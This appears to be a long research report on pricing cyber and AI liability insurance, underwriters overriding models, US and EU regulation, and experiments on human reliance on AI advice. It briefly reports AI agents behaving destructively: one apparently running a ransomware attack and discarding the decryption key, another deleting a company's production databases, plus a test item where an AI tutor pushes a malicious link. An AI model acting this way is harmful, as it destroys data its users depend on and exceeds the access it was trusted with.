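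Differences between insurers are equally hard to interpret. Loss ratios among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups ranged from 9% to 96% in 2024, according to the NAIC. Some groups may have better models or underwriters, but the groups also sell different kinds of policy to different customers, and a few large claims can make up most of a group's losses in one year.

### Prices since the surge

The loss ratio has started to rise again. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) gives AM Best's figure for 2025 as 53%, up 4.3 points from 2024 and the first above 50% since the surge. A price cut of about 8% with unchanged claims would have produced the same increase, so the increase alone doesn't show that attacks became more expensive.

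Prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026. Graham contrasts this with the ransomware surge, when higher losses quickly led to higher prices. AM Best also reports that claims by third parties, such as customers whose data leaked, are rising by 30%. These claims take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies is less certain.

Currat and colleagues note that the price an insurer charges depends on the cost of reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and how much risk the insurer wants, as well as on the technical price and competition. Market-wide repricing is therefore an unreliable substitute for a good model. Prices rose after the ransomware losses but have since fallen while the loss ratio was rising.

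### Attacks that use AI

Past cyber claims may be a poor guide to future ones because attackers and defenders have new tools. AI models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software faster than human teams, which helps whoever uses them first. Currat and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive interviewed in *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), is more optimistic about the defenders and says the media has exaggerated the threat.

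According to Reuters' *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*, clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh's head of cyber for the US and Canada attributes a significant number of them to AI. The increase is too large to be ordinary chance if the incidents were independent, but one widely shared weakness could account for many of them. The figures also don't measure what the incidents cost insurers, which may not be known for years.

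The kind of loss may also change. *Agentic AI and the law* (Artzt and deVadoss) describes a July 2026 attack that the security firm Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own. The agent encrypted a company's database but discarded the key, so paying a ransom would not have recovered the data. An insurer whose past claims were mostly ransoms would have little basis for pricing an attack like this, where the cost comes from lost data and interrupted business.

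This is concept drift. A firm that installs security updates once a month would give the same answer on an application form this year as last year, even if attackers now exploit new weaknesses within days.

Insurers try to compensate with scenarios, simulating what an event such as the failure of a large cloud provider would cost across their customers. Currat and colleagues report that three main vendors supply the models, which can give different results for the same portfolio. Experts still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, so human judgement affects the technical price before an underwriter sees it. An underwriter who defers to the model may therefore be relying on another person's guess.

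Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reports that warnings about AI attacks from the head of the bank JPMorgan had not raised cyber insurers' rates by October. Rosanes (2026), in *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem*, describes attacks becoming cheaper while premiums are under pressure. An underwriter who believes the warnings can add a surcharge but may lose the customer to a cheaper quote.

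Most cyber policies do not exclude AI attacks. Currat and colleagues report that the reinsurer Munich Re considers the AI risks in traditional cyber policies manageable and sees no need for broad exclusions yet.

### Liability for AI systems

A company can also suffer or cause a loss through its own AI system, without any attacker. Many policies neither include nor exclude such losses, which insurers have started to call "silent AI". The name comes from "silent cyber", the same problem with cyberattacks. About 85% of insured losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware came through property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, so property insurers had to pay some claims for a risk they had never priced. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, reports that silent cyber is gradually spreading to other property and casualty policies.

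This time insurers have moved earlier to exclude AI risks, at least from general liability policies. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. Some have also sought approval to exclude every claim involving AI from policies that cover directors or professional mistakes.

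An exclusion spares the insurer from estimating a price, but the customer then has to bear the loss or find cover elsewhere.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have tended to add wording that confirms cover for AI. They often limit their exposure with a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a customer with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. That sublimit reduces the most the insurer can lose on an AI claim by 90%, but it doesn't make the price more accurate.

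A cyber policy may not cover the loss a customer expects it to cover. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds, using access PocketOS had given it. Cyber policies are usually written for break-ins by unauthorised people, and nobody had broken in here. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording for autonomous systems. It is similarly unclear whether a loss involving a self-driving car would fall under motor or cyber insurance.

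A few companies, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell insurance that directly covers AI failures such as false outputs, poor performance and intellectual property infringement. But they have few past claims on which to base prices, and even AI developers are still learning what autonomous systems can do.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers adjust premiums for features of an AI system that correlate with risk, even when they can't measure precisely how much each feature affects expected losses. It also proposes discounts for effective safeguards, citing discounts of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and up to 25% in cyber insurance. Discounts might encourage companies to install better safeguards, but a percentage from another industry doesn't show how much a safeguard reduces AI losses. If a safeguard cuts expected claims by only 5%, a 25% discount makes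 the price less accurate than no discount would.

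## Surveys and official rules: who may override the model, and who does

An underwriter with the authority to override a model may still accept its price. In a small American survey, nearly all the underwriters who worked with predictive models could override them at least sometimes, but most had at some point used a result they disagreed with. Regulators have started asking insurers to show that human review changes decisions. Neither the survey nor the rules measure whether overrides make prices more accurate, and the survey had no questions about unfamiliar risks.

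### When underwriters give way

In January 2019, Larzelere invited 77 professional contacts to take an online survey, and 47 replied. One was a property underwriter, whose answers Larzelere left out. The other 46 mostly insured businesses against liability claims. Of these, 28 used tools based on predictive models, all but one of them for pricing.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can you override the model? | Always 10, sometimes 17, never 1 |
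| Have you ever disagreed with its result but used it anyway? | Yes 24, no 4 |
| If so, how did you feel? | Frustrated 16, no reaction 5, satisfied 1, other 2 |
| Has your approach to underwriting changed? | Examine risks less 7, no change 13, other 8 |

The 24 who had given way could pick several reasons from a list, and they picked 68 in all, nearly three each. The choices included having no way to override, guidelines that required the model's result, too little time to request approval, too little confidence, and not feeling strongly enough to ask. Larzelere reports that many cited their guidelines, and many, including some of the most experienced, cited a lack of confidence or conviction. One underwriter with 15 years in the job didn't have strong enough data to support an override. Another, with 25 years, didn't know enough about claims in a particular state.

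An insurer would need to treat these reasons differently. More authority would help an underwriter whose guidelines forbid an override, but wouldn't help one who lacks data. Deferring to the model can also be the right decision. If the underwriter with 25 years' experience knew little about claims in that state, the model may well have had the better estimate. The survey didn't compare anyone's judgement with later claims, so it can't show whether deferring was right.

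The survey also can't show how often underwriters accept a model price they doubt. The question was whether they had ever done so, which means someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it every week. Seventeen of the 28 said they agreed with the model only some of the time. This suggests that disagreements were common, but the underwriters may have overridden the model in most of those cases.

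All ten who could always override the model had worked in underwriting for at least 13 years, but six others with that much experience had no more freedom than those with less.

The sample was small and far from random. Most or all of the respondents worked in the Mid-Atlantic region, and 37 of the 46 had more than ten years' experience. Larzelere didn't ask who employed them, so many of the answers could reflect the rules of a few companies. Larzelere had resented a rigid model at a previous employer, and tried to limit the effect of that bias by testing the questions on colleagues first. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who examine risks less would run from about 13% to 43%. The answers predate the generative AI tools that many insurers now use.

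### How less practice could weaken judgement

The seven underwriters who said they examine risks less chose an answer that included the reason "I know I will just have to do what the model says". This may be sensible, since careful analysis has little value if it can't affect the price. But an underwriter who stops analysing ordinary submissions may be less able to analyse unusual ones. Larzelere became interested in the subject because of a trainee who liked having the machine make the decision.

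Suppose a trainee prices 400 policies a year, and 5% of them lead to a claim. Over five years, the trainee works on 2,000 policies and sees 100 claims. If software prices nine in ten of those policies, the trainee works on 200 and sees ten claims. The trainee can learn very little from ten claims, spread over several types of business, about which types the model underprices. The trainee also sees fewer ordinary firms, which makes it harder to recognise an unusual one.

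The trainee might instead learn more about unfamiliar risks than before, if the remaining 200 policies are the difficult ones and the trainee has time to study each properly. That depends on whether the insurer uses the saved time for study or for more quotes, and on whether anyone tells the trainee how the policies turned out.

The evidence from insurance is thin. Larzelere's survey measured how much effort underwriters said they made, not how well they priced. Larzelere also quotes a 2019 McKinsey report by Chester, Ebert and McNeill, who had seen some insurers put the model's output ahead of their underwriters' judgement. They reported that results got worse, staff lost faith in the models, and underwriting skills declined because the companies discouraged judgement. They recommend using the technical price as guidance and allowing deviations. Their account fits the theory, but it is based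 on what they observed as consultants, and they did not measure skill.

Other professions offer better measurements. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

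How much skill people lose when they rely on automation may depend on the kind of skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Spotting a model's failure is closer to these mental tasks than to flying by hand. But pilots and doctors can often learn of a mistake within minutes or days, while a liability underwriter may wait years, so the size of any loss could be quite different in insurance.

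### What American regulators ask

American states regulate insurance, and the NAIC writes guidance for them. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect only in states that adopt it. *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (InsuranceNewsNet) notes that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. About 24 states had adopted it according to *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (Mondaq), and Davis (2026), in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*, reports that more than half had by September 2026.

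The bulletin tells insurers to adopt a written programme for managing AI and to match their controls to the risk, taking into account how far people are involved in the final decision. It doesn't tell them to have a person approve every price. Davis describes the bulletin as requiring insurers to document how AI supports rather than replaces underwriting decisions, but "requiring" is too strong for a guidance document.

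In a March 2026 issue brief quoted by Mondaq, the NAIC argues that existing insurance law applies to insurers' decisions whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes them. An underwriter who overrides a model must therefore still follow the filed rating plan, including its caps on credits and debits.

The NAIC has also drafted an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questionnaires for state examiners, and twelve states began testing it in March 2026. Version 5.0 appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). According to its instructions, the questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI programme. But examiners cite their legal authority when they ask them, so insurers have to answer. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts that the supplement will become the standard for such inquiries, even in states outside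 the trial.

Under version 5.0, an examiner can ask what limits the insurer places on inputs from outside the training data for each high-risk model. The examiner can also ask how the insurer monitors drift, whether a person takes part in decisions that affect customers, and how the insurer finds and resolves errors. However, the insurer sets the criteria for classifying a model as high-risk.

The next drafts went further on human review. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners using version 7.0 should consider whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision and enough experience to evaluate the tool. They should also check whether overrides happen, whether the insurer documents them, and what its override and escalation rates are. The working group planned to propose this version for adoption at the NAIC's November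 14–17, 2026, meeting.

An override rate shows whether reviewers ever change the model's prices, but not whether the changes are good. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 submissions, of which the model badly misprices 50, and each team overrides 100, a rate of 10%. The first team catches 40 of the 50 bad prices and changes 60 good ones. The second changes 95 good prices and catches only five bad ones, as many as it would expect to catch by choosing at random.

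Version 7.0 also lets regulators leave GLMs and other fixed formulas out of the inquiry, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. That is reasonable for the formula itself, since a regulator can read its factors in the filing. But a filing doesn't show which submissions fell outside the GLM's data or what the underwriters did about them, and a regulator that excludes the GLM may never ask about either.

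States can also act on their own. In early December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Insurers don't have to follow these proposals yet.

### What insurers say about human decisions

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the NAIC's working group in August 2026 that insurers asked about AI governance most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. According to the NAIC minutes, this mostly comes up in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much documentation of it. Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process, and that the reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the result. These were discussion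 points and don't change how AM Best rates insurers.

Insurers say much the same in public. Mike Maletsky, who runs underwriting transformation at the specialty insurer Hiscox, told Davis that the company uses AI to remove administrative work and show underwriters more information, but an underwriter still says yes or no. The head of CFC's American business takes a similar position in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026).

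These are statements of policy, not evidence about the accuracy of the resulting prices. Maletsky also says AI helps Hiscox handle more business without adding staff. Underwriters will have more time to examine unusual cases if AI saves more time than the extra submissions take, and less if it saves less, even though a person still makes every decision.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on insurance pricing only in life and health insurance, where it classes AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it, and the insurer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such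 output.

The system has to record events automatically. The insurer has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months and monitor how the system works in use.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems. Whether they already bind insurers depends on whether that delay became law before the original start date. Either way, they wouldn't cover the nurse's malpractice policy or the insurance on the courier's self-driving vans, because neither is life or health insurance.

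In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on most other uses of AI in insurance. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and said it explains existing insurance law without adding requirements. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, monitor their systems and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. Insurers could meet that expectation in several ways, and the opinion doesn't specify how to record overrides.

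### A sound exception process

An exception process runs from the first doubt about a price to a later check against claims. Insurers have to design most of it themselves, because the rules cover some parts more fully than others.

| Step | United States | EU AI Act, for life and health pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | Examiners may ask about inputs outside the training data | No fixed trigger, but overseers must be able to detect anomalies |
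| Authority to override | Filed plans limit adjustments; examiners may ask whether reviewers have real authority | Required |
| Written reason | Many states require evidence on file for schedule credits and debits; examiners may ask about other overrides | Automatic logs required, but no written reason for each override |
| Second review | Examiners may ask whether reviewers can escalate a decision | Not required for insurance |
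| Comparison with later claims | Examiners may ask for override rates and about model monitoring | General monitoring required, but no comparison of overrides with claims |

The process starts with a trigger. Software can refer a submission whose features are rare in the training data, as long as the threshold doesn't produce more false alarms than underwriters can handle. An underwriter should also be able to refer a submission for reasons the form doesn't capture, such as a covering letter that mentions self-driving vans. The insurer should send a small random sample of the remaining submissions for review, because otherwise it won't find out what its triggers miss.

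When an underwriter reaches the limit of their authority, the case should move to someone with more. An insurer might let an underwriter change a price by up to 15% and a senior underwriter by up to 40%, and have a manager and an actuary decide anything larger together. An underwriter who thinks the courier should pay twice the technical price could then take the case to the manager and actuary. If the filed plan doesn't allow such a price, the manager can decline the risk or change the cover.

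The approval also has to be quick. If it takes three days and the broker wants a quote by this evening, the underwriter may well use the model's price. This would be an example of the lack of time on Larzelere's list.

The written reason should separate the underwriter's view of the risk from the commercial decision. Suppose the technical price for the courier is $10,000. The underwriter thinks the expected claims justify $13,000 but charges $11,500 because of competition. A log with only the technical and charged prices would show a 15% surcharge, half what the underwriter believed the risk required. The log should include all three prices, the model version, and a sentence or two on how the underwriter expects losses to happen.

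The log should also record disagreements that don't lead to an override. A log of price changes would not show the 24 underwriters in Larzelere's survey who used a result they disagreed with. Adding one question, about what price the underwriter would have chosen, would let insurers check later whether the underwriter was right to accept the model's result.

Underwriters who can't override the price may change the inputs instead. Larzelere cites a 2019 study by Bader and Kaiser, who found that people who lose their attachment to a decision may put it off, work around the system or manipulate the data. For example, an underwriter who wants to charge the courier more could enter a longer radius of use for its vans. The change wouldn't be logged as an override, and the false entry would end up in the data for the next model. Insurers could detect such changes by keeping the original answers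 along with any edits.

For a large override, the second reviewer should write down an estimate before seeing the first reviewer's. Otherwise the second estimate may repeat the first one's errors, as when insurers copy each other's rates, and averaging the two would remove little of them. Both reviewers should see the same documents, including any the model didn't use.

The last step, comparing overrides with claims, takes years. Suppose underwriters raise the prices of 400 policies because they expect 26 claims a year, while the model expects 20. Chance alone would typically move the yearly count by four or five, so one year's results couldn't show which forecast was closer. If the same policies stayed with the insurer for four years, the forecasts would be 104 and 80, and chance would typically move the total by about nine or ten. The insurer could then start to tell the forecasts apart,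 if it had kept the records for much longer than the six months in the AI Act.

The comparison should include referred policies whose prices the underwriters did not change. If policies with a 30% surcharge produce about 30% more claims than the model predicted, and the unchanged policies produce about as many as predicted, the underwriters are picking out the right customers. If both groups produce 15% more, the model's predictions are too low for both, and the insurer would have done better to raise every price by 15%.

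## Experiments on people working with a model that is wrong

An insurer can wait years to find out whether an override was right. Researchers can find out much sooner in experiments by using questions whose answers they already know. They show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and record who follows the model and who overrides it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

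People in these experiments override the model fairly often, but they are only somewhat more likely to do so when it is wrong. Most of them were members of the public, and in most tasks they chose between categories instead of setting a price. The results are therefore better evidence about the kinds of mistake people make than about how far an underwriter's override would move a price towards the right one.

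### When an override pays

An underwriter who replaces the model's price improves it only if the underwriter's error on that submission is smaller than the model's. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are unfamiliar, and the average errors are as follows:

| Submission | Model's error | Underwriter's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100 | $200 |
| Unfamiliar | $600 | $350 |

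If the model sets every price, the average error is $110. If the underwriter sets every price, it is $203.

The detector in the earlier example referred 180 of the unfamiliar submissions and 490 ordinary ones. An underwriter who replaced the price on all 670 would remove 180 × $250 = $45,000 of error and add 490 × $100 = $49,000, so the insurer would do slightly better to ignore the referrals. If the underwriter replaced only the 180 unfamiliar prices, the error on those submissions would fall by 42%. The average error across all submissions would fall only a little, to $105.50, because unfamiliar submissions are rare.

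If an override gains g on an unfamiliar submission and loses l on an ordinary one, overriding produces a net gain when more than l / (g + l) of overrides fall on unfamiliar submissions. Here that threshold is 100/350, or 28.6%, but only 26.9% of the referrals are unfamiliar.

An underwriter can also average the model's price with their own estimate. If the model's price is $600 too low and the underwriter's estimate is $1,000 too high, the average is only $200 too high because the errors partly cancel. If both were too low, the average would also be too low, and it would be less accurate than the closer of the two.

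Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when combining two judgements is safe. They consider a person who knows how good their own judgement is but is unsure how good the model is. If the model carries at least some minimum of information and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, there is a way of using both that is sure to beat the person alone. If the errors are positively correlated, such a guarantee exists only when

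γ < δ × v,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's output and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. The more the two err together, the better the model or the worse the person has to be.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to an insurer that knows its model's record but is unsure about its underwriter. Byun and Wilder found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Asking the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Underwriters who learned from the same past claims as the model probably share some of its errors.

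### An early test with unfamiliar cases

Experiments on AI advice usually draw the test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, which favours the model. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) was an early attempt to include cases of a kind absent from the training data.

The experiments used three tasks. In two, participants read a short profile of a defendant and predicted either whether that person would break the terms of pretrial release or whether they would commit another crime within two years. In the third, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The researchers trained a simple linear model for each task, using only defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served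 as the unfamiliar cases.

Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon's crowdworking site, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. A sixth of them had no help from the model. Their accuracy compares with the model's as follows:

| Task | Person alone, familiar | Model, familiar | Person alone, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
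| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Liu and colleagues mainly measure how much more or less accurate people working with the model are than the model alone on the same cases. On familiar cases, every group did significantly worse than the model in every task. On unfamiliar cases, people still did worse at identifying professions. In the two tasks about defendants, they roughly matched the model, and no group did significantly better.

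People caught up with the model mainly because the model got worse. In the release task, its accuracy fell by 13.4 points, while that of unaided participants fell by 5.0. Guessing would have scored 50%, so neither was good at predicting what young defendants would do. Overrides help only if the person is better than the model on unfamiliar cases, and here both did worse on them. The model's drop isn't typical, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for age and length to make it as large as possible.

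In the release task, participants did show one sign of good judgement, agreeing with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. In most groups, though, they also agreed less often with its correct predictions for the young defendants. They seem to have become warier of the model in general, which helps when the model is mostly wrong but does harm otherwise.

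### Rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer of the people who tried each question was correct for 49.9%.

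People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have improved on the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The best actual rule, which used the confidence of both, added 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then concentrated on questions where the model was least confident, much as an insurer might refer its most doubtful submissions. They showed 46 new participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results on 122 of these questions were:

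| Participants | Accuracy where the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Shown two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% |

Only the gain in the middle column was statistically significant. When the model was wrong, participants still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, compared with 77% when it was right. Of the suggestions they adopted when it was wrong, 22% were correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right.

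Participants who rejected the suggestions on those questions were correct only 28.9% of the time. Persuading more people to reject the model's answer would have helped little, because most of them didn't have a better one. Similarly, the underwriter who sees that the video-only nurse fits no row of the rating plan still has to work out what to charge her.

Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into parts and having people answer only the parts the model was unsure about. This didn't significantly change accuracy on either set of questions, but it failed completely on the ones about suspicious behaviour. In one example, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model broke the question into ten parts about gardening, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A referral screen that prompted an underwriter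 to check the weight, territory and radius of use of the courier's vans would have the same flaw, because none of those checks concerns the missing drivers.

### More agreement without better judgement

For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars and asked each whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts set the correct answers. Participants saw photographs, specifications and an AI model's prediction for each car. The researchers chose the cars so that the prediction was right for 75% of them.

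One group saw only the overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. The table gives each outcome as a share of all judgements, so a group could score at most 75% in the second column and 25% in the third.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
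| Overall verdict only | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Anyone who always followed the advice would have scored 75%, more than any group did. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their judgements, and about two thirds of those overrides turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The other 32% corrected an error, compared with the 25% expected if participants had chosen at random which advice to override.

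The fullest display raised the total by 5.1 points, mostly because people agreed with the advice more often. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice instead of 67.8%, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice instead of 43.8%. (The differences in overriding wrong advice across the four groups could be chance.) Whether such a change helps depends on p, the share of advice that is right. In percentage points, accuracy changes by

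9.6p − 8.4(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above about 47%. If the same people had behaved in the same way with advice that was right a quarter of the time, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points. An insurer that tested a new screen on ordinary submissions could therefore see better results and still have made its underwriters worse at handling unfamiliar ones.

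When the verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing participants both cut their overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing both made almost no difference. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed the accuracy at 75% in both cases. Matching estimates from several tree-based models could reassure underwriters in the same way, although such models can share the same error.

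### Aids that helped people catch errors

Warnings about particular cases have produced the most promising results. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had people adjust an algorithm's predictions for cases like its training data and cases outside it. The cases outside the training data needed larger adjustments. Participants who saw both kinds of case adjusted them too similarly, and ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind.

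An underwriter would make this mistake by adding 15% to the price of every referral when the ordinary ones need no change and the unfamiliar ones need a 60% increase. This experiment measured how far people moved a prediction, unlike the tasks with yes-or-no answers, so it is the closest of these studies to an insurance override.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants when a case lay outside the training data, and the average distance from the best prediction fell by 35%. Telling them when a case was familiar cut it by 28%, and giving both messages cut it by 49%. If these participants started with the same excess error as those in the first experiment, they would still do 24% to 41% worse with both messages than people who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment found that the messages also worked when some cases were only just outside the training range.

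An insurer could generate similar messages with a simple range check. But the check would label the courier's self-driving vans as familiar, because every answer on the form is ordinary, and an underwriter who trusted that label would have less reason to read the covering letter. When the form may omit the feature that matters, it is therefore riskier to tell underwriters that a case is familiar than to warn them that it is not.

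General warnings have some effect too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a simulated medical setting how often an AI system was wrong, expressed either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to reduce the influence of the system's mistakes. A warning like this could make an underwriter more careful, but the underwriter still wouldn't know which submissions need the care.

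Explanations have helped less. Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the model's prediction changed. This interactive version didn't significantly improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with a fixed display that highlighted the important features. Participants in the tasks about defendants still found it more useful. In the release task, those who had used it were more likely to name age and type of offence as important, and less likely to name prior convictions, which predicted the outcome better.

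Written explanations improved overall accuracy in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. Accuracy rose because participants followed correct advice more often, but they caught no more of the wrong advice. An explanation describes how the model used the information it had, so it can't reveal much about a fact that nobody entered.

The evidence on training is weak. Liu and colleagues showed some participants up to six worked examples with the model's reasoning and the correct answers, then took the model away. In the tasks about defendants, they did no better than participants who had seen only two plain examples. But they had practised for only a few minutes, so the result may not apply to underwriters, who spend years on one class of business.

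Asking people to form a view before they see the model's answer has a better rationale, but the evidence for it here is indirect. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice. It reduced overreliance but took more effort. An insurer could try it by asking underwriters to enter their own price for a referred submission before they see the technical price. Their errors would then be less likely to repeat the model's, and Byun and Wilder find that two judgements are worth combining when this is the case.

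*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. The aids had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices.

### How far this is from underwriting

Experience could make underwriters better than these participants at spotting an odd submission, but it could also make them overconfident. In a fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. But an insurance pricing model can give a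 narrow confidence interval for a firm 40 times larger than any in its data, so this policy could automate the submissions that most need human review.

The studies also differ in feedback. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each training example, within minutes of the judgement. Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback, which is closer to the position of an underwriter whose liability claims haven't arrived yet. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them. An underwriter who has agreed with the model on hundreds of ordinary nurses may then trust its price for the video-only nurse, although those cases don't show whether it prices her correctly.

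Experiments with yes-or-no answers can't measure how well people correct a wrong price. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who overrides a wrong one is right, but an underwriter who rejects a wrong price may correct it only partly or replace it with a worse one. Tests in which professionals set prices for risks without data are therefore more informative about insurance.

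## Experiments on underwriters and actuaries pricing uncertain risks

An underwriter who overrides the model on an unfamiliar submission has to set a price without a reliable probability of loss. Since the 1980s, researchers have put insurance professionals in roughly this position by describing a risk with either a clear or a vague probability and asking for a premium. The professionals usually charge more when the probability is vague. In a separate experiment, however, underwriters at one insurer gave widely different prices for the same routine files, so the size of any surcharge for vagueness may depend heavily on who receives the file.

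Because the risks in these experiments were invented and no claims followed, the results show how professionals set prices but not whether their adjustments brought prices closer to the true expected claims.

### The surcharge for a vague probability

Economists call a probability ambiguous when there is too little data to estimate it or when experts disagree about it. An ambiguity loading is the extra amount an insurer charges because a probability is ambiguous.

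In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) surveyed 469 North American actuaries with an average of 14 years' experience. Each actuary advised an imaginary computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair. The researchers told some of the actuaries that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. They gave others the same figure as a best estimate, but said the experts disagreed and the actuaries should not feel confident in it. In some versions the computers broke down independently, while in others either all of them would fail because of a single manufacturing flaw or none would.

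A later paper, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, gives median results for a manufacturer selling 100,000 computers. They imply these minimum prices per computer, before expenses:

| Chance of breakdown | Expected cost | Independent, experts agree | Independent, experts disagree | All or none fail, experts agree | All or none fail, experts disagree |
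|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
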